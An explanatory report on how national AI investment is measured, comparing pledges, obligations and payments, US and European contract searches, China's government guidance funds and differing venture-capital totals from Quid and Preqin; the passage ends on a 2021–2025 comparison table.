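# National AI investment: how it is measured, what it has cost, and what it says about future capability and returns

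## What counts as a country's investment in AI

National investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that a country's government, companies and investors put into developing AI systems, building the data centres that run them, and preparing people and firms to use them. No official statistic measures it yet. The national accounts, from which statisticians compute gross domestic product (GDP), have no separate line for AI, so analysts combine figures from government budgets, databases of start-up funding, company reports and political announcements.

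*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) puts AI investment in the European Union at €257 billion for 2023. An earlier European Commission project, AI Watch, estimated €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020, up 20–28% from the year before. Even if the higher estimate had kept growing at 28% a year, it would have reached only about €34 billion by 2023, so most of the gap has to come from what the two teams counted.

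Analysts still treat money as a sign of how serious a country is about AI, for decent reasons. Money leaves records that outsiders can add up, which is hardly true of talent or political will. Spending is also stronger evidence of commitment than a minister's praise, because a billion spent on servers can't be spent on hospitals. And Korea and France at least report their figures in currencies that can be converted into each other. Governments want these figures too. *What gets measured gets managed*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, lists what policymakers hope to learn: whether they invest enough, whether they invest in the right areas, and how they compare with others. The argument that spending shows commitment is the weak one, because it holds only for money that has actually been spent, and announcing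 a plan costs very little.

The OECD's main complaint about headline figures is that they measure different things. According to its *Measuring AI investment*, some are actual expenditure, while others are soft promises, budget allocations or multi-year political plans. Their scope ranges from research and development (R&D) alone to everything including military AI. Few come with enough detail for an outsider to verify them.

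### From pledge to payment

A pledge is an announced intention to spend. Some pledges come with contracts or penalties that make them expensive to drop, but many do not. Public money must pass through several legal steps between announcement and payment, which the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) describes for federal spending. Congress passes an appropriation act that gives an agency the authority to spend a sum. The agency incurs an obligation when it legally commits to pay, for instance by signing a contract for equipment. The payment, or outlay, occurs when cash leaves the treasury. Some of the money may never be spent, because authority that an agency does not use within its period (typically one or several years) lapses, and Congress can cancel it sooner.

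So four officials could give four different but correct figures for the same programme in the same year. Comparing one country's five-year pledge with another's annual payments overstates the first country's annual spending at least fivefold, even if it pays everything it pledged.

### Flows, stocks and prices

An investment flow is money invested during a period, usually a year. A capital stock is what remains in use from past investment at a given moment, after wear and obsolescence. The official measure of the flow is gross fixed capital formation. Eurostat (2023), the EU's statistical office, defines it as resident producers' investment in fixed assets, less disposals, during a given period. Fixed assets are things that producers use repeatedly for more than a year, including software and R&D as well as buildings and machines.

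The difference matters more for AI than for roads because AI servers go out of date quickly. A country that spent heavily some years ago may have little useful computing capacity left. Cumulative totals make this harder to see. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports that AI infrastructure firms raised $256.1 billion in venture capital (equity funding for young, unlisted companies that investors expect to grow fast) between 2012 and 2025. That figure adds up fourteen years of funding without subtracting anything for firms that failed or machines that have since been scrapped.

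The same data are nominal, meaning that each year's deals are recorded in that year's money. Venture capital for AI firms fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, then recovered to $258.7 billion in 2025. Prices rose over those four years, so the 2025 sum bought less of most things. It bought more computing power, however, because the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing power fell steeply, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) show in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Whether investment fully recovered in real terms therefore depends on whether the figures are adjusted for wages or for the price of computing power.

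Comparing countries also requires choosing an exchange rate. Market rates convert a sum at the price of the currency, while purchasing-power rates convert it according to what it buys at home, which raises the figures for countries with low wages and prices. The market rate is right for chips bought on the world market in dollars, but purchasing power is more accurate for local engineers' salaries. AI budgets include both, so either rate is wrong for part of the money. Dividing investment by GDP avoids the conversion but doesn't show how much a country spends. In the OECD's *Investment*, Switzerland has the highest rate of investment in information and communication technology in 2024, at 6.5% of GDP, although the United States spends more in total.

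### Spending that is not investment

Expenditure is any money paid out. The national accounts count it as investment only if it buys or creates a lasting asset. This distinction is awkward to apply to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the case of computing time rented from a cloud company, a firm that hires out the capacity of its data centres. If an AI developer uses the time to train a new model and books it as R&D, statisticians record investment. If a car maker uses the time, possibly on the same servers, to run its production line, they record an intermediate input, something used up in making something else.

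Fonteneau and colleagues define investment much more broadly, as putting resources into physical or intangible assets in the expectation of future benefits. They include spending on skills, which covers corporate training and the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, and makes up 41% of their €257 billion total. They calculate the AI part of each broad total by multiplying it by an estimated share, called an AI intensity coefficient. They say the result is not gross fixed capital formation, but a separate OECD brief on venture capital mistakenly calls the top of their range, €294 billion, "AI-related capital formation".

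The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts lists AI systems as an asset for the first time, within computer software, but Fonteneau and colleagues do not expect the first national estimates until around 2029–2030. Even those estimates will value a model that a company builds for itself at the cost of building it plus a mark-up, which may be far from what the model is worth.

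### Whose money, and in which country

Public investment comes from governments and private investment from everyone else. On the broad definition, private money made up about 73% of the EU total in 2023. The two are not always easy to separate, because states also invest through funds. A sovereign wealth fund that buys shares in a start-up is spending public money, but its stake can still appear in a venture capital database.

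Assigning money to a country is harder. An analyst can go by where the investor sits, where the recipient has its base, or where the asset stands. The OECD's venture data for 2025 allow a comparison of the first two:

| | Received by AI firms there | Supplied by investors there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194.0 billion | $124.0 billion |
| EU27 | $15.8 billion | $14.5 billion |
| China | $13.9 billion | $17.2 billion |
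| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | $20.7 billion |

Britain ranks last of the four as a recipient and second as an investor. The $70 billion gap between what the US received and what US investors put in probably overstates how much foreign money flowed in. The OECD attributes 56% of worldwide investment to US investors, which implies a total of about $221 billion, but recipients worldwide took in $258.7 billion. Some of the difference presumably came from investors whose country the database doesn't record.

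Counting investment by where the assets are located gives yet another result. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, and Carpinelli and colleagues quote its president as saying that more than half would go to the United States. A count by headquarters would assign the full amount to the United States, but a count by location could assign tens of billions of it to other countries.

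Companies can move intellectual property between countries on paper, which they can't do with a data centre. Ireland is the standard example of how this can distort investment figures. According to the OECD, its recorded R&D investment fell from 11.4% of GDP in 2023 to 5.1% in 2024 as multinationals restructured and transferred assets abroad. Spending on R&D performed in Ireland fell only from 1.5% to 1.4% of GDP over the same period.

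### One sum through every measure

The government of a hypothetical country pledges $5 billion for AI over five years. In the first year, the legislature appropriates $1.2 billion, and ministries obligate $1 billion of that and pay out $200 million in cash. Meanwhile, a private fund invests $400 million in a start-up. The start-up pays a cloud company $300 million for computing power to train a model, and the cloud company buys $300 million of imported servers.

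| Measure | First-year figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $5 billion | Five years of intentions |
| Appropriation | $1.2 billion | Authority to spend |
| Obligation | $1 billion | Contracts and grants that bind the government |
| Payment | $200 million | Cash that has left the treasury |
| Venture capital | $400 million | The fund's purchase of shares |
| Start-up's expenditure on computing | $300 million | Also the cloud company's revenue |
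| Capital expenditure | $300 million | The cloud company's purchase of servers |
| Gross fixed capital formation, private side | $300 million or $600 million | The servers, plus the training run if it counts as R&D |
| Direct effect of the servers on GDP | Zero | Investment less imports |

In that year the treasury paid out $200 million and the fund $400 million, for a total of $600 million. That is less than a tenth of the $7 billion a press office could announce by adding the pledge, the obligation, the funding round, the cloud bill and the servers. The larger figure counts the obligation twice, because it is part of the pledge, and counts the same $300 million three times as it passes from one organization to the next.

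This is double counting. Analysts can avoid it by measuring at one point along the money's path, counting either what the original funders put in or what the final buyers acquired. The OECD applies this principle to its venture figures. Its *Preqin data* explains that they leave out deals in which one investor buys shares from another, since the start-up gets none of that money. The double counting in the invented country would be worse if the fund had raised its $400 million from the government. China's government guidance funds, state-initiated funds meant both to earn returns and to serve state priorities, can work this way. When they do, the same money is counted in both the public and private totals.

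Money can circulate between an investor and the company it funds. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Amazon holds a stake in the AI developer Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can therefore return as cloud revenue, which Amazon can then spend on servers, and each transaction is recorded.

The zero in the last row of the table needs explaining. Statisticians compute GDP from spending as

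GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is household consumption, I private investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. The servers add $300 million to I. They also add $300 million to M, which the formula subtracts, and the two cancel. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) makes the point with an imported car: its $30,000 price enters consumption and comes out again as an import, because GDP measures only what a country produces. The subtraction is a correction and implies no loss. What the cloud company then does with the servers is domestic production, so if the training run counts as R&D, its $300 million does enter GDP.

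Subtracting imports makes a large difference in American data. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before technology imports are subtracted, and almost 0.3 points after. For the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Soto and colleagues' estimate that AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The gross figure is the better guide to computing capacity, because the imported servers are installed in American data centres. Measuring what the boom adds to American output requires subtracting the imports.

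### From money to returns

Most uses of these figures assume that money leads to returns in three steps. Money buys inputs, such as chips, electricity, data and researchers' time. Inputs produce capability, meaning what AI systems can do, as shown by tests or by real work. Capability produces returns, either private ones to the investor or social ones to everybody. People who infer a country's prospects from its spending rely on all three steps.

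Investment in AI can fail to produce the expected inputs, capability or returns. A billion dollars buys fewer inputs when a shortage raises the price of memory chips. A model that passes expert examinations may still fail at ordinary office tasks. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments regularly find that workers complete tasks faster with AI, but productivity in the American industries most exposed to it has so far kept roughly to its earlier trend relative to other industries. One reason they suggest is that a faster programmer adds little to a firm's output when something else limits it.

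The direction of cause is also less clear than the chain suggests. Soto and colleagues draw on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to describe a sequence in which capability improves before investment surges. Generative AI fits this sequence fairly well, since venture funding for it rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If capability attracts investment as well as resulting from it, finding both in one country does not show which caused the other. A country can also reach the end of the chain without funding the beginning, because its firms can rent models that investors in other countries financed.

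## Government spending on AI

Few governments publish a budget line for AI, so researchers have to estimate total spending from records that agencies keep for other reasons. Some search individual contracts and grants for AI terms and add up the matches. Others start from research budgets and estimate AI's share. The United States publishes enough data for both methods, but their results differ severalfold for roughly the same years. China publishes far less, and much of its state funding for AI companies goes through investment funds that appear in neither kind of record.

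### Searching contracts and grants

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, builds its American total from individual federal awards. It covers contracts, through which the government buys something, and grants, which mostly pay for research. It also covers other transaction agreements (OTAs), flexible deals that fall outside the usual procurement rules. According to the survey's appendix, the contracts and OTAs come mainly from the Federal Procurement Data System and the grants from USAspending, a public database of federal awards. The search has four steps:

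1. The team compiles a dictionary of AI terms. It takes core terms from an OECD study of research grants and adds words that a language model finds in similar contexts, after a person has checked them.
2. A program looks for these terms in the text of each award.
3. Two further models estimate how likely it is that each match is really about AI.
4. Staff read the matches that score below 20%, and all high-value awards whatever their score.

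Deciding how much of a matching award to count is harder, because many awards run for years and change over time. Suppose an agency gives a hospital a grant for medical imaging in 2019 and obligates $7 million by 2022. In 2023 it adds a machine-learning task and obligates another $3 million. Stanford HAI used to count the whole $10 million, including the $7 million obligated before the project involved AI. It now counts only the $3 million that came after AI first appeared in the award. Agencies also cancel obligations, and a cancellation that applies to the older part of a project would wrongly reduce the AI total. Stanford HAI therefore ignores any cancellation reported within a year of the first AI transaction.

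The new rule gives much lower estimates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used the old rule, found $19.7 billion in grants and $5.2 billion in contracts for 2013–23, or about $25 billion in total. The 2026 edition finds $14.6 billion for the same eleven years. Estimates for the early years fell most proportionally. For 2013, the old rule gave $230 million in grants alone, while the new one gives about $80 million in total.

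For 2013–24, the 2026 edition arrives at these figures:

| | 2013–24 | 2024 alone | Number of awards | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $15.9 billion | $5.05 billion | 22,364 | $304,000 |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $0.69 billion | 3,347 | $150,000 |
| OTAs | $0.65 billion | $0.12 billion | 185 | $1.0 million |
| Total | $20.4 billion | $5.86 billion | 25,896 | |

Agencies obligated about 72% of the twelve-year total in the final three years, so the annual average for the whole period understates recent spending.

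In 2024, the Defense Department accounted for 74% of US federal spending on AI through contracts and other transaction agreements (OTAs), followed by the Treasury with 7% and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 5%. Spending through grants was more than six times as large, and Defense supplied only 2% of it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supplied 42%, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) 38%. Defense accounted for about 12% of the total across all three kinds of award.

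That share would be higher if the data included classified contracts, which do not appear in public databases. The search also misses spending by state and city governments, and the salaries of government employees who build or run AI systems, because salaries are neither contracts nor grants. The federal records are also incomplete. According to Stanford HAI, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 49 agencies reported nothing to USAspending. Those agencies had over $5 billion in outlays of all kinds in fiscal year 2022.

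When AI is only part of a larger contract, the total can end up too low or too high. The search misses target-recognition software that the Air Force buys as part of an aircraft if the contract description mentions only the aircraft. But if an agency adds a small machine-learning task to a large computing contract and the description mentions it, all later obligations under that contract may count as AI spending, including money for the help desk. The descriptions are too short to show which error is larger.

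### Europe's figures

Stanford HAI reports that European governments committed about $3.7 billion through AI contracts in 2013–24. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The contracts come from Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's procurement journal, and several British databases, but Northern Ireland is not covered. The team machine-translates the texts into English before searching them. EU law only requires governments to publish tenders above certain values, but some countries publish smaller ones too, so coverage varies by country.

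Unlike the American figures, these European figures leave out grants, for which Stanford HAI could not find comparable data. Grants make up 78% of the American total. European governments may not divide their money in a similar way, but if they do, contracts account for about a fifth of their AI spending.

The other difference is that many of the European amounts are contract ceilings. European agencies often buy through framework agreements, which fix terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years. The published record gives the maximum and may never show how much the agency bought. In 2024, European governments awarded about $1.25 billion in AI contracts by this count, against $0.81 billion in American contracts and OTAs. Because the European figure consists partly of ceilings and the American one of obligations, the comparison doesn't establish that Europe has overtaken the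 United States in buying AI.

Stanford HAI presents the two sets of results separately, and its 2025 edition warned against comparing countries directly. Revisions in the 2026 edition support that warning. In the 2025 edition, American government contracts for 2013–23 were worth $5.2 billion, about nine times the British total of $568 million. In the 2026 edition, the American figure for those years is lower and the British one has roughly doubled to $1.1 billion, which reduces the ratio to about three.

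### How $675 million became $4.6 billion

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a much higher figure. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They reported that the value of these contracts rose by almost 1,200% in a year, from $355 million to $4.561 billion. By this count, the government spent more on AI contracts in the year to August 2023 than Stanford HAI finds for twelve years.

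But the $4.561 billion is potential value, the most the government could pay if it used every contract in full. It had obligated $675 million. Larson and colleagues report both numbers, and explain that obligations indicate current investment while potential value indicates future appetite. The government had obligated nothing under 251 of the contracts, 226 with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each. Those ceilings add up to $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total potential value.

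Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set these ceilings at the largest sum they were authorized to sign for. If so, the ceilings reflect signing rules more than the department's plans for AI. The report still presents the surge as a shift from experiments to implementation, but 251 contracts with no money in them are weak evidence for that.

The figure also probably covers more than one year. The report counts 657 Defense Department contracts but only 489 new contracts across all agencies, so at least some of its totals must include earlier years. If the dollar totals also include earlier years, the new contracts added about $4.2 billion in potential value and only $414 million in obligations. Three of the report's four authors later gave different dates. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes the same batch as running from January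 2022 to September 2023, about twenty months.

Their update finds an even wider gap between obligated funds and potential contract value. The government had obligated $7.2 billion on contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

Even when analysts count only obligations, their totals differ because they disagree about which contracts are AI contracts. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, from a firm that sells market research to government contractors, finds $5.6 billion in obligations over three fiscal years. Stanford HAI finds about $1.9 billion in contracts for the matching calendar years. Part of Deltek's total comes from orders under a Pentagon contract called Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services, whose title suggests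 much ordinary office computing. At the low end, Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in Defense Department AI contracts over the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| | Period | Amount | What it adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2013–24 | $3.9 billion | Obligations after AI first appears in a contract |
| Larson and colleagues | To August 2023 | $675 million | Obligations |
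| Larson and colleagues | To August 2023 | $4.6 billion | Potential value |
| Deltek | Fiscal years 2022–24 | $5.6 billion | Obligations on prime contracts |
| Fortune | Two years to late 2024 | $670 million | Defense Department contract awards |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023–March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Obligations |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023–March 2026 | $91.8 billion | Potential value |

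The Defense Department also objected to the 2024 Brookings figures. An official told TIME that the department had requested $874 million for AI research, development, testing and evaluation in fiscal year 2022, and $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2024. These are requests to Congress rather than obligations, and they cover only research, whereas a contract search counts any purchase whose description mentions AI. The Brookings count may still be accurate, but the official's numbers show that it is a poor guide to the department's research effort.

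### Research budgets

Budget figures avoid the keyword problem because each agency reports what it spends on AI research. US agencies report through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates computing research across the federal government. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires consistent reporting of AI research spending, and NITRD publishes the results each year in a supplement to the president's budget.

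The supplement separates "core AI" spending, which funds projects whose main purpose is AI research, from "AI crosscut" spending. The crosscut covers projects that have a different main purpose but include AI work, such as a cybersecurity project that uses machine learning to detect intrusions. The core figure alone leaves out this AI work in other fields, but a total that includes the crosscut depends on each agency's judgement about what belongs in it.

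Each supplement also covers three years at different stages of the budget. The NITRD supplement for fiscal year 2025 gives actual funding for 2023, the sums Congress enacted for 2024 and the president's request for 2025. A trend line through all three therefore mixes actual spending with requested spending. Deltek's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022) reports a request of $1.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2023, nearly 6% more than the year before. Some of the apparent growth may come from better reporting, since that supplement was the first to include certain Defense Department figures.

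The budget reports can include work that a search of awards misses, such as research done in government laboratories. The NITRD supplement for fiscal year 2026 lists among its participants the Air Force and Army research laboratories, which employ their own scientists. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service, points out that the totals exclude classified programmes. They also exclude purchases of AI for everyday use, because these are not research.

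The $1.8 billion request is less than half of the $4.0 billion in AI grants that Stanford HAI finds for 2023, even though the budget reports cover more kinds of research spending. The most likely explanation is that the two sources count grants differently. The Stanford total can include the full value of a cancer grant that uses machine learning to read scans, while an agency preparing a budget report would probably put the same grant under health or count only part of it as AI. Neither method is wrong, but the gap is too large to quote a figure for "federal AI research spending" without saying which measure it comes from.

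The OECD study *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) compiled a list of terms and used it to search for AI-related grants in 13 funding databases from eight OECD countries and the EU. Stanford HAI later borrowed from this list. AI-related research funding in these databases rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the largest funders were NIH, NSF and the EU's research programme.

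The comparison is fairer than most because it uses the same terms to identify AI research in every country. However, the amounts are in current prices, so inflation accounts for a little of the growth. Changes in fashionable terminology may account for more, since a statistician who wrote "pattern recognition" in a grant proposal in 2001 had good reason to write "machine learning" in 2019. Project databases also leave out the lump sums that governments give universities and research institutes, which decide how much of the money to spend on AI. The comparison therefore understates AI spending in countries that fund research mainly through lump sums.

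### China's research and procurement

Stanford HAI left China out of its contract search for lack of data. Outsiders estimating Chinese spending on AI research usually have to multiply the published budget of a wider research programme by an AI intensity coefficient, the share assumed to go to AI. The result depends heavily on that share. For a $100 billion research budget, a 2% share gives $2 billion and an 8% share gives $8 billion, and both may look reasonable to someone who cannot see the individual projects.

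The most frequently cited attempt to measure Chinese government spending on AI research is a 2019 paper by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, cite it for an estimate that the Chinese government invested up to $10 billion in AI research in 2018. That figure is the top of a range, and the CSET paper's title calls its findings provisional. Beraja and colleagues add that the spending has grown rapidly since, but give no later total.

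The same economists estimate that American public investment in AI research projects was around $6 billion over the first two years of Joe Biden's presidency. At the top of the CSET range, China would have spent about three times as much per year, and done so earlier. At a lower point in the range, the two countries could have spent about the same. The evidence shows that China's government was not neglecting AI research in 2018, but it doesn't establish which country spent more.

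Governments also buy AI, in addition to funding research. Beraja and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about facial recognition and other applications, put Chinese government procurement of AI at $5.6 billion a year. That is about seven times Stanford HAI's 2024 total for American contracts and OTAs. Much of the difference could come from definitions, since Deltek's total for American contracts is about three times Stanford's.

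### Guidance funds

China's governments also buy shares in AI companies through guidance funds. The size of such a fund can be measured in at least three ways: the fundraising target its founders announce, the amount backers have paid in or committed, and the amount the fund has invested in companies. For example, if a city announced a $10 billion fund, raised $6 billion and invested $3 billion, reports that quoted the target would overstate the money reaching companies more than threefold.

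Beraja and colleagues explain that a government agency typically runs the fund and contributes money from taxes and land sales. State-owned companies and state banks supply much of the rest. All of this is state money in a broad sense, but a bank's contribution does not come out of the government's budget as a research grant does.

Beraja and colleagues combined three Chinese databases to find out where the money went. Two of them, Zero2IPO and CVSource, record funds and their deals. The researchers warn that these two may over-represent prominent and successful deals because much of the information is public or self-reported, so they checked the data against the third, Tianyancha, which holds registration and shareholder records for over 80 million Chinese firms and branches.

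Guidance funds put 73% of their money into other funds, which often invest in further funds, so tracing it was laborious. The team followed the shareholdings down through four layers, stopping at any firm that makes or sells something, and linked over 90% of the money to such firms. This avoids double counting money that passes through several funds. The final dataset covers 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 firms.

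The team identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions that companies file when they register. The search terms include "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "automation" and "robotics". About 1.4 million firms match. This definition is broad, and companies can influence it, since a firm that hopes for state money has a reason to put "artificial intelligence" in its description. Government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 of these firms between 2000 and 2023, in more than 20,000 transactions. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by a centre on the Chinese economy, incorrectly describes all 1.4 million firms as recipients.

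It is less clear what the $912 billion figure for all sectors measures. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as money that the funds invested over the decade to mid-2023, and in another as the funds' total capital. They also say that AI firms received 23% of the money invested. If that 23% is $184 billion, the funds invested about $800 billion in total. The other $112 billion could be capital that the funds had raised but not yet invested, or money that the team could not trace to a firm. The $184 billion figure is safer because it is the sum of transactions with identified companies.

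The $184 billion Chinese figure is not directly comparable with the $20.4 billion in Stanford HAI's American total, though it is nine times as large. The Chinese figure covers 23 years and every level of government, while the American one covers twelve years and only the federal government. The Chinese figure also includes "automation" firms that an American search would probably exclude. In addition, the American government does not get its grants back, whereas the Chinese state receives shares that may pay dividends or raise money when the fund sells them. The eventual cost to the Chinese state could therefore be much lower than $184 billion, or even negative.

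The estimate is more useful as a correction to private figures. Quartz reports that the 2026 AI Index uses it to argue that private investment figures understate Chinese spending. The index finds $12.4 billion of private investment in China in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States. The private figure surely does understate Chinese spending, but a total built up over 23 years can't simply be added to one year's investment. The yearly amount may also have changed since the data end. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year from 2019, as the economy slowed and the rules tightened.

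### When state money comes first

Supporters of guidance funds argue that, besides providing money, the funds also find promising companies early and bring in private investors. Beraja and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Private and government funds both invested in 4,115 of the AI firms, and the government invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software, because outsiders would have had little else to judge them by. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal about the firm.

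The 71% covers only firms that received both government and private money, so it is not the chance that private money follows state money. It leaves out the 5,508 AI firms that took government money but had not attracted a private fund. If the share holds for all 4,115 firms with both, government funds reached about 8,400 firms before any private fund did, and private money followed in roughly 35% of them. Some of the others may still attract it, since the data stop in 2023.

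The order of events also does not show that state money caused the later investment. Fund managers may pick firms that were already going to do well, and Beraja and colleagues find signs of this. Firms that took money from a fund in their own region later produced more software than firms that took money from elsewhere, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. The researchers attribute this to local funds knowing things about firms that the data do not show. If that is right, some of these firms might have found private money anyway, a year or two later. A third factor could also drive both investments. For example, when a city decides to install facial recognition cameras, its fund and then private investors may back a local camera firm because they expect the city to order from it.

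Firms with government backing increased their software production by around 500% by the end of 2023, more than firms with private backing. But they started from a much lower base. The average privately backed firm had produced three times as much software when it received its investment. For example, a firm that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many programs. Privately backed firms still finished with the larger total. These figures also don't measure whether anyone used the software.

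The firms the funds chose did considerably better than firms without funding. This gives the funds' defenders some support, because the chosen firms should have done no better if officials had mostly handed money to friends. Beraja and colleagues make this argument against theories of simple waste, though they accept that political connections may be part of what attracts private investors. They leave open whether the gains were worth the money, or whether other policies would have achieved more. A better test would compare firms that a fund narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, which requires the funds' records of rejected applicants as well as the names of the companies they backed.

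## Venture capital and other private funding

Figures for private AI funding come from companies that track financing deals and sell the data. They collect deals from press releases, regulatory filings and reports by investors, and record who raised money, when, how much and from whom. Someone then has to decide which of the funded companies are AI companies. For its AI Index, Stanford HAI uses data from Quid, an analytics firm. The OECD uses data from Preqin, a British firm that follows private capital markets. Their totals for 2025 differ by $86 billion:

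| 2025 | Stanford HAI (Quid), private investment | OECD (Preqin), venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| World | $344.7 billion | $258.7 billion |
| United States | $285.9 billion | $194.0 billion |
| China | $12.4 billion | $13.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Generative AI, worldwide | $170.9 billion | $35.3 billion |

### Finding deals and labelling companies

Quid holds profiles of more than 8 million companies. According to the appendix of Stanford HAI's 2026 report, Quid takes investment data from Capital IQ, a financial-data service, and fills gaps from Crunchbase, a database that covers many young start-ups. A search then selects companies whose descriptions or websites contain "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning".

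In this data, private investment means financing for matching companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It covers venture capital and private equity, which is investment in unlisted companies of any age. It can also include debt, because Quid's definition of a private placement covers shares and debt that a company issues to selected investors. The $1.5 million threshold makes little difference to the total, since a thousand excluded companies would together have raised at most $1.5 billion.

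The OECD counts only venture capital, but it uses a longer list of terms than Quid to find AI companies. Preqin sorts companies by industry and theme, and the OECD adds a keyword search of their descriptions. Its keywords include techniques such as "reinforcement learning" and applications such as "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". A start-up that sells "predictive analytics" is in the OECD's data, but it is in Quid's only if its description or website also uses one of Quid's four terms.

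Both methods label whole companies, so all of a company's funding counts as AI funding, whatever it spends the money on. The largest private AI deal of 2022 listed in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) is $2.54 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric carmaker. GAC Aion raised another $1.11 billion that year, and Hozon, also an electric carmaker, raised $0.76 billion in two rounds. Those four deals make up a third of the $13.4 billion that the report gives for private AI investment in China. The two carmakers may well use AI, but much of the money presumably went into factories and batteries. Argentina's place in the world's top ten that year depends on the accuracy of one entry, $1.5 billion for a drone company, which makes up nearly all of the national total.

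Companies often announce a funding round without giving the amount, as with 324 of the 5,505 private deals in Quid's data for 2025. Stanford HAI's reported average of $66.5 million per deal is the total divided by the other 5,181 deals, so the 324 apparently add nothing to the total. If each was worth about $5 million, the total is about $1.6 billion too low. If they were average-sized, it is about $21.5 billion too low, but that is less likely because companies usually like to publicize a large round.

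The OECD fills in some missing deal amounts in its online data with a median, the middle value when deals are ranked by size. In AI venture capital the median is far below the mean, because a few enormous deals raise the mean. Filling a thousand gaps with the 2025 median of $5 million would add $5 billion, while using the mean of $35.8 million would add almost $36 billion. The median is the safer choice, although it would greatly understate an undisclosed billion-dollar round.

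### Why the 2025 totals differ

The entire gap between the two world totals comes from the United States. Quid's American figure is $92 billion higher than Preqin's, but its figure for all other countries is about $6 billion lower. Private equity and debt probably explain part of the American gap, and the OECD's longer list of keywords may explain why it finds more money outside the United States. Outsiders can't tell how much each choice contributes. Our World in Data, a research group that republishes the Quid figures, warns in *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) that the source does not fully disclose its methodology or what it leaves out.

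The download date may matter too. The OECD downloaded its data on 9 January 2026 and says Preqin often adds deals retroactively, especially small ones, so the OECD's figure for 2025 will probably rise.

The British figures are harder to reconcile, because three large deals with British AI companies total $6.7 billion in Preqin's data, more than Quid finds for the whole country. Quid must treat at least one of these deals differently. It may assign the company to another country, date the deal to another year, record a smaller sum, or not label the company as AI.

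For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, Stanford HAI's figure is almost five times the OECD's. This may be because Quid, Stanford HAI's data provider, also searches company websites, and a developer's website is likely to mention "generative AI" somewhere. Missing search terms alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The OECD's list includes "text generation", "stable diffusion" and "coding assistant" but omits "large language model" and "foundation model", terms many developers use for what they build. Quid's list is even shorter, with only three ways of writing "generative AI".

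The total for generative AI depends heavily on how a few companies are classified. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than the $35.3 billion the OECD counts as generative for the entire year. The five largest deals in the OECD's data add up to nearly $63 billion, so at least $27 billion of that must have gone to companies it does not class as generative. The OECD places Anthropic, Mistral and xAI in IT infrastructure and hosting, an industry that took in $109.3 billion. A company in that industry can still count as generative, so the more likely problem is that the OECD's keywords miss some developers. Its generative total is almost certainly too low, and Stanford HAI's $170.9 billion is the better estimate of what generative AI companies raised.

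### Did funding double or only recover?

The two sources also disagree about the past:

| | Stanford HAI (Quid) | OECD (Preqin) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | $257.3 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | $123.6 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $258.7 billion |
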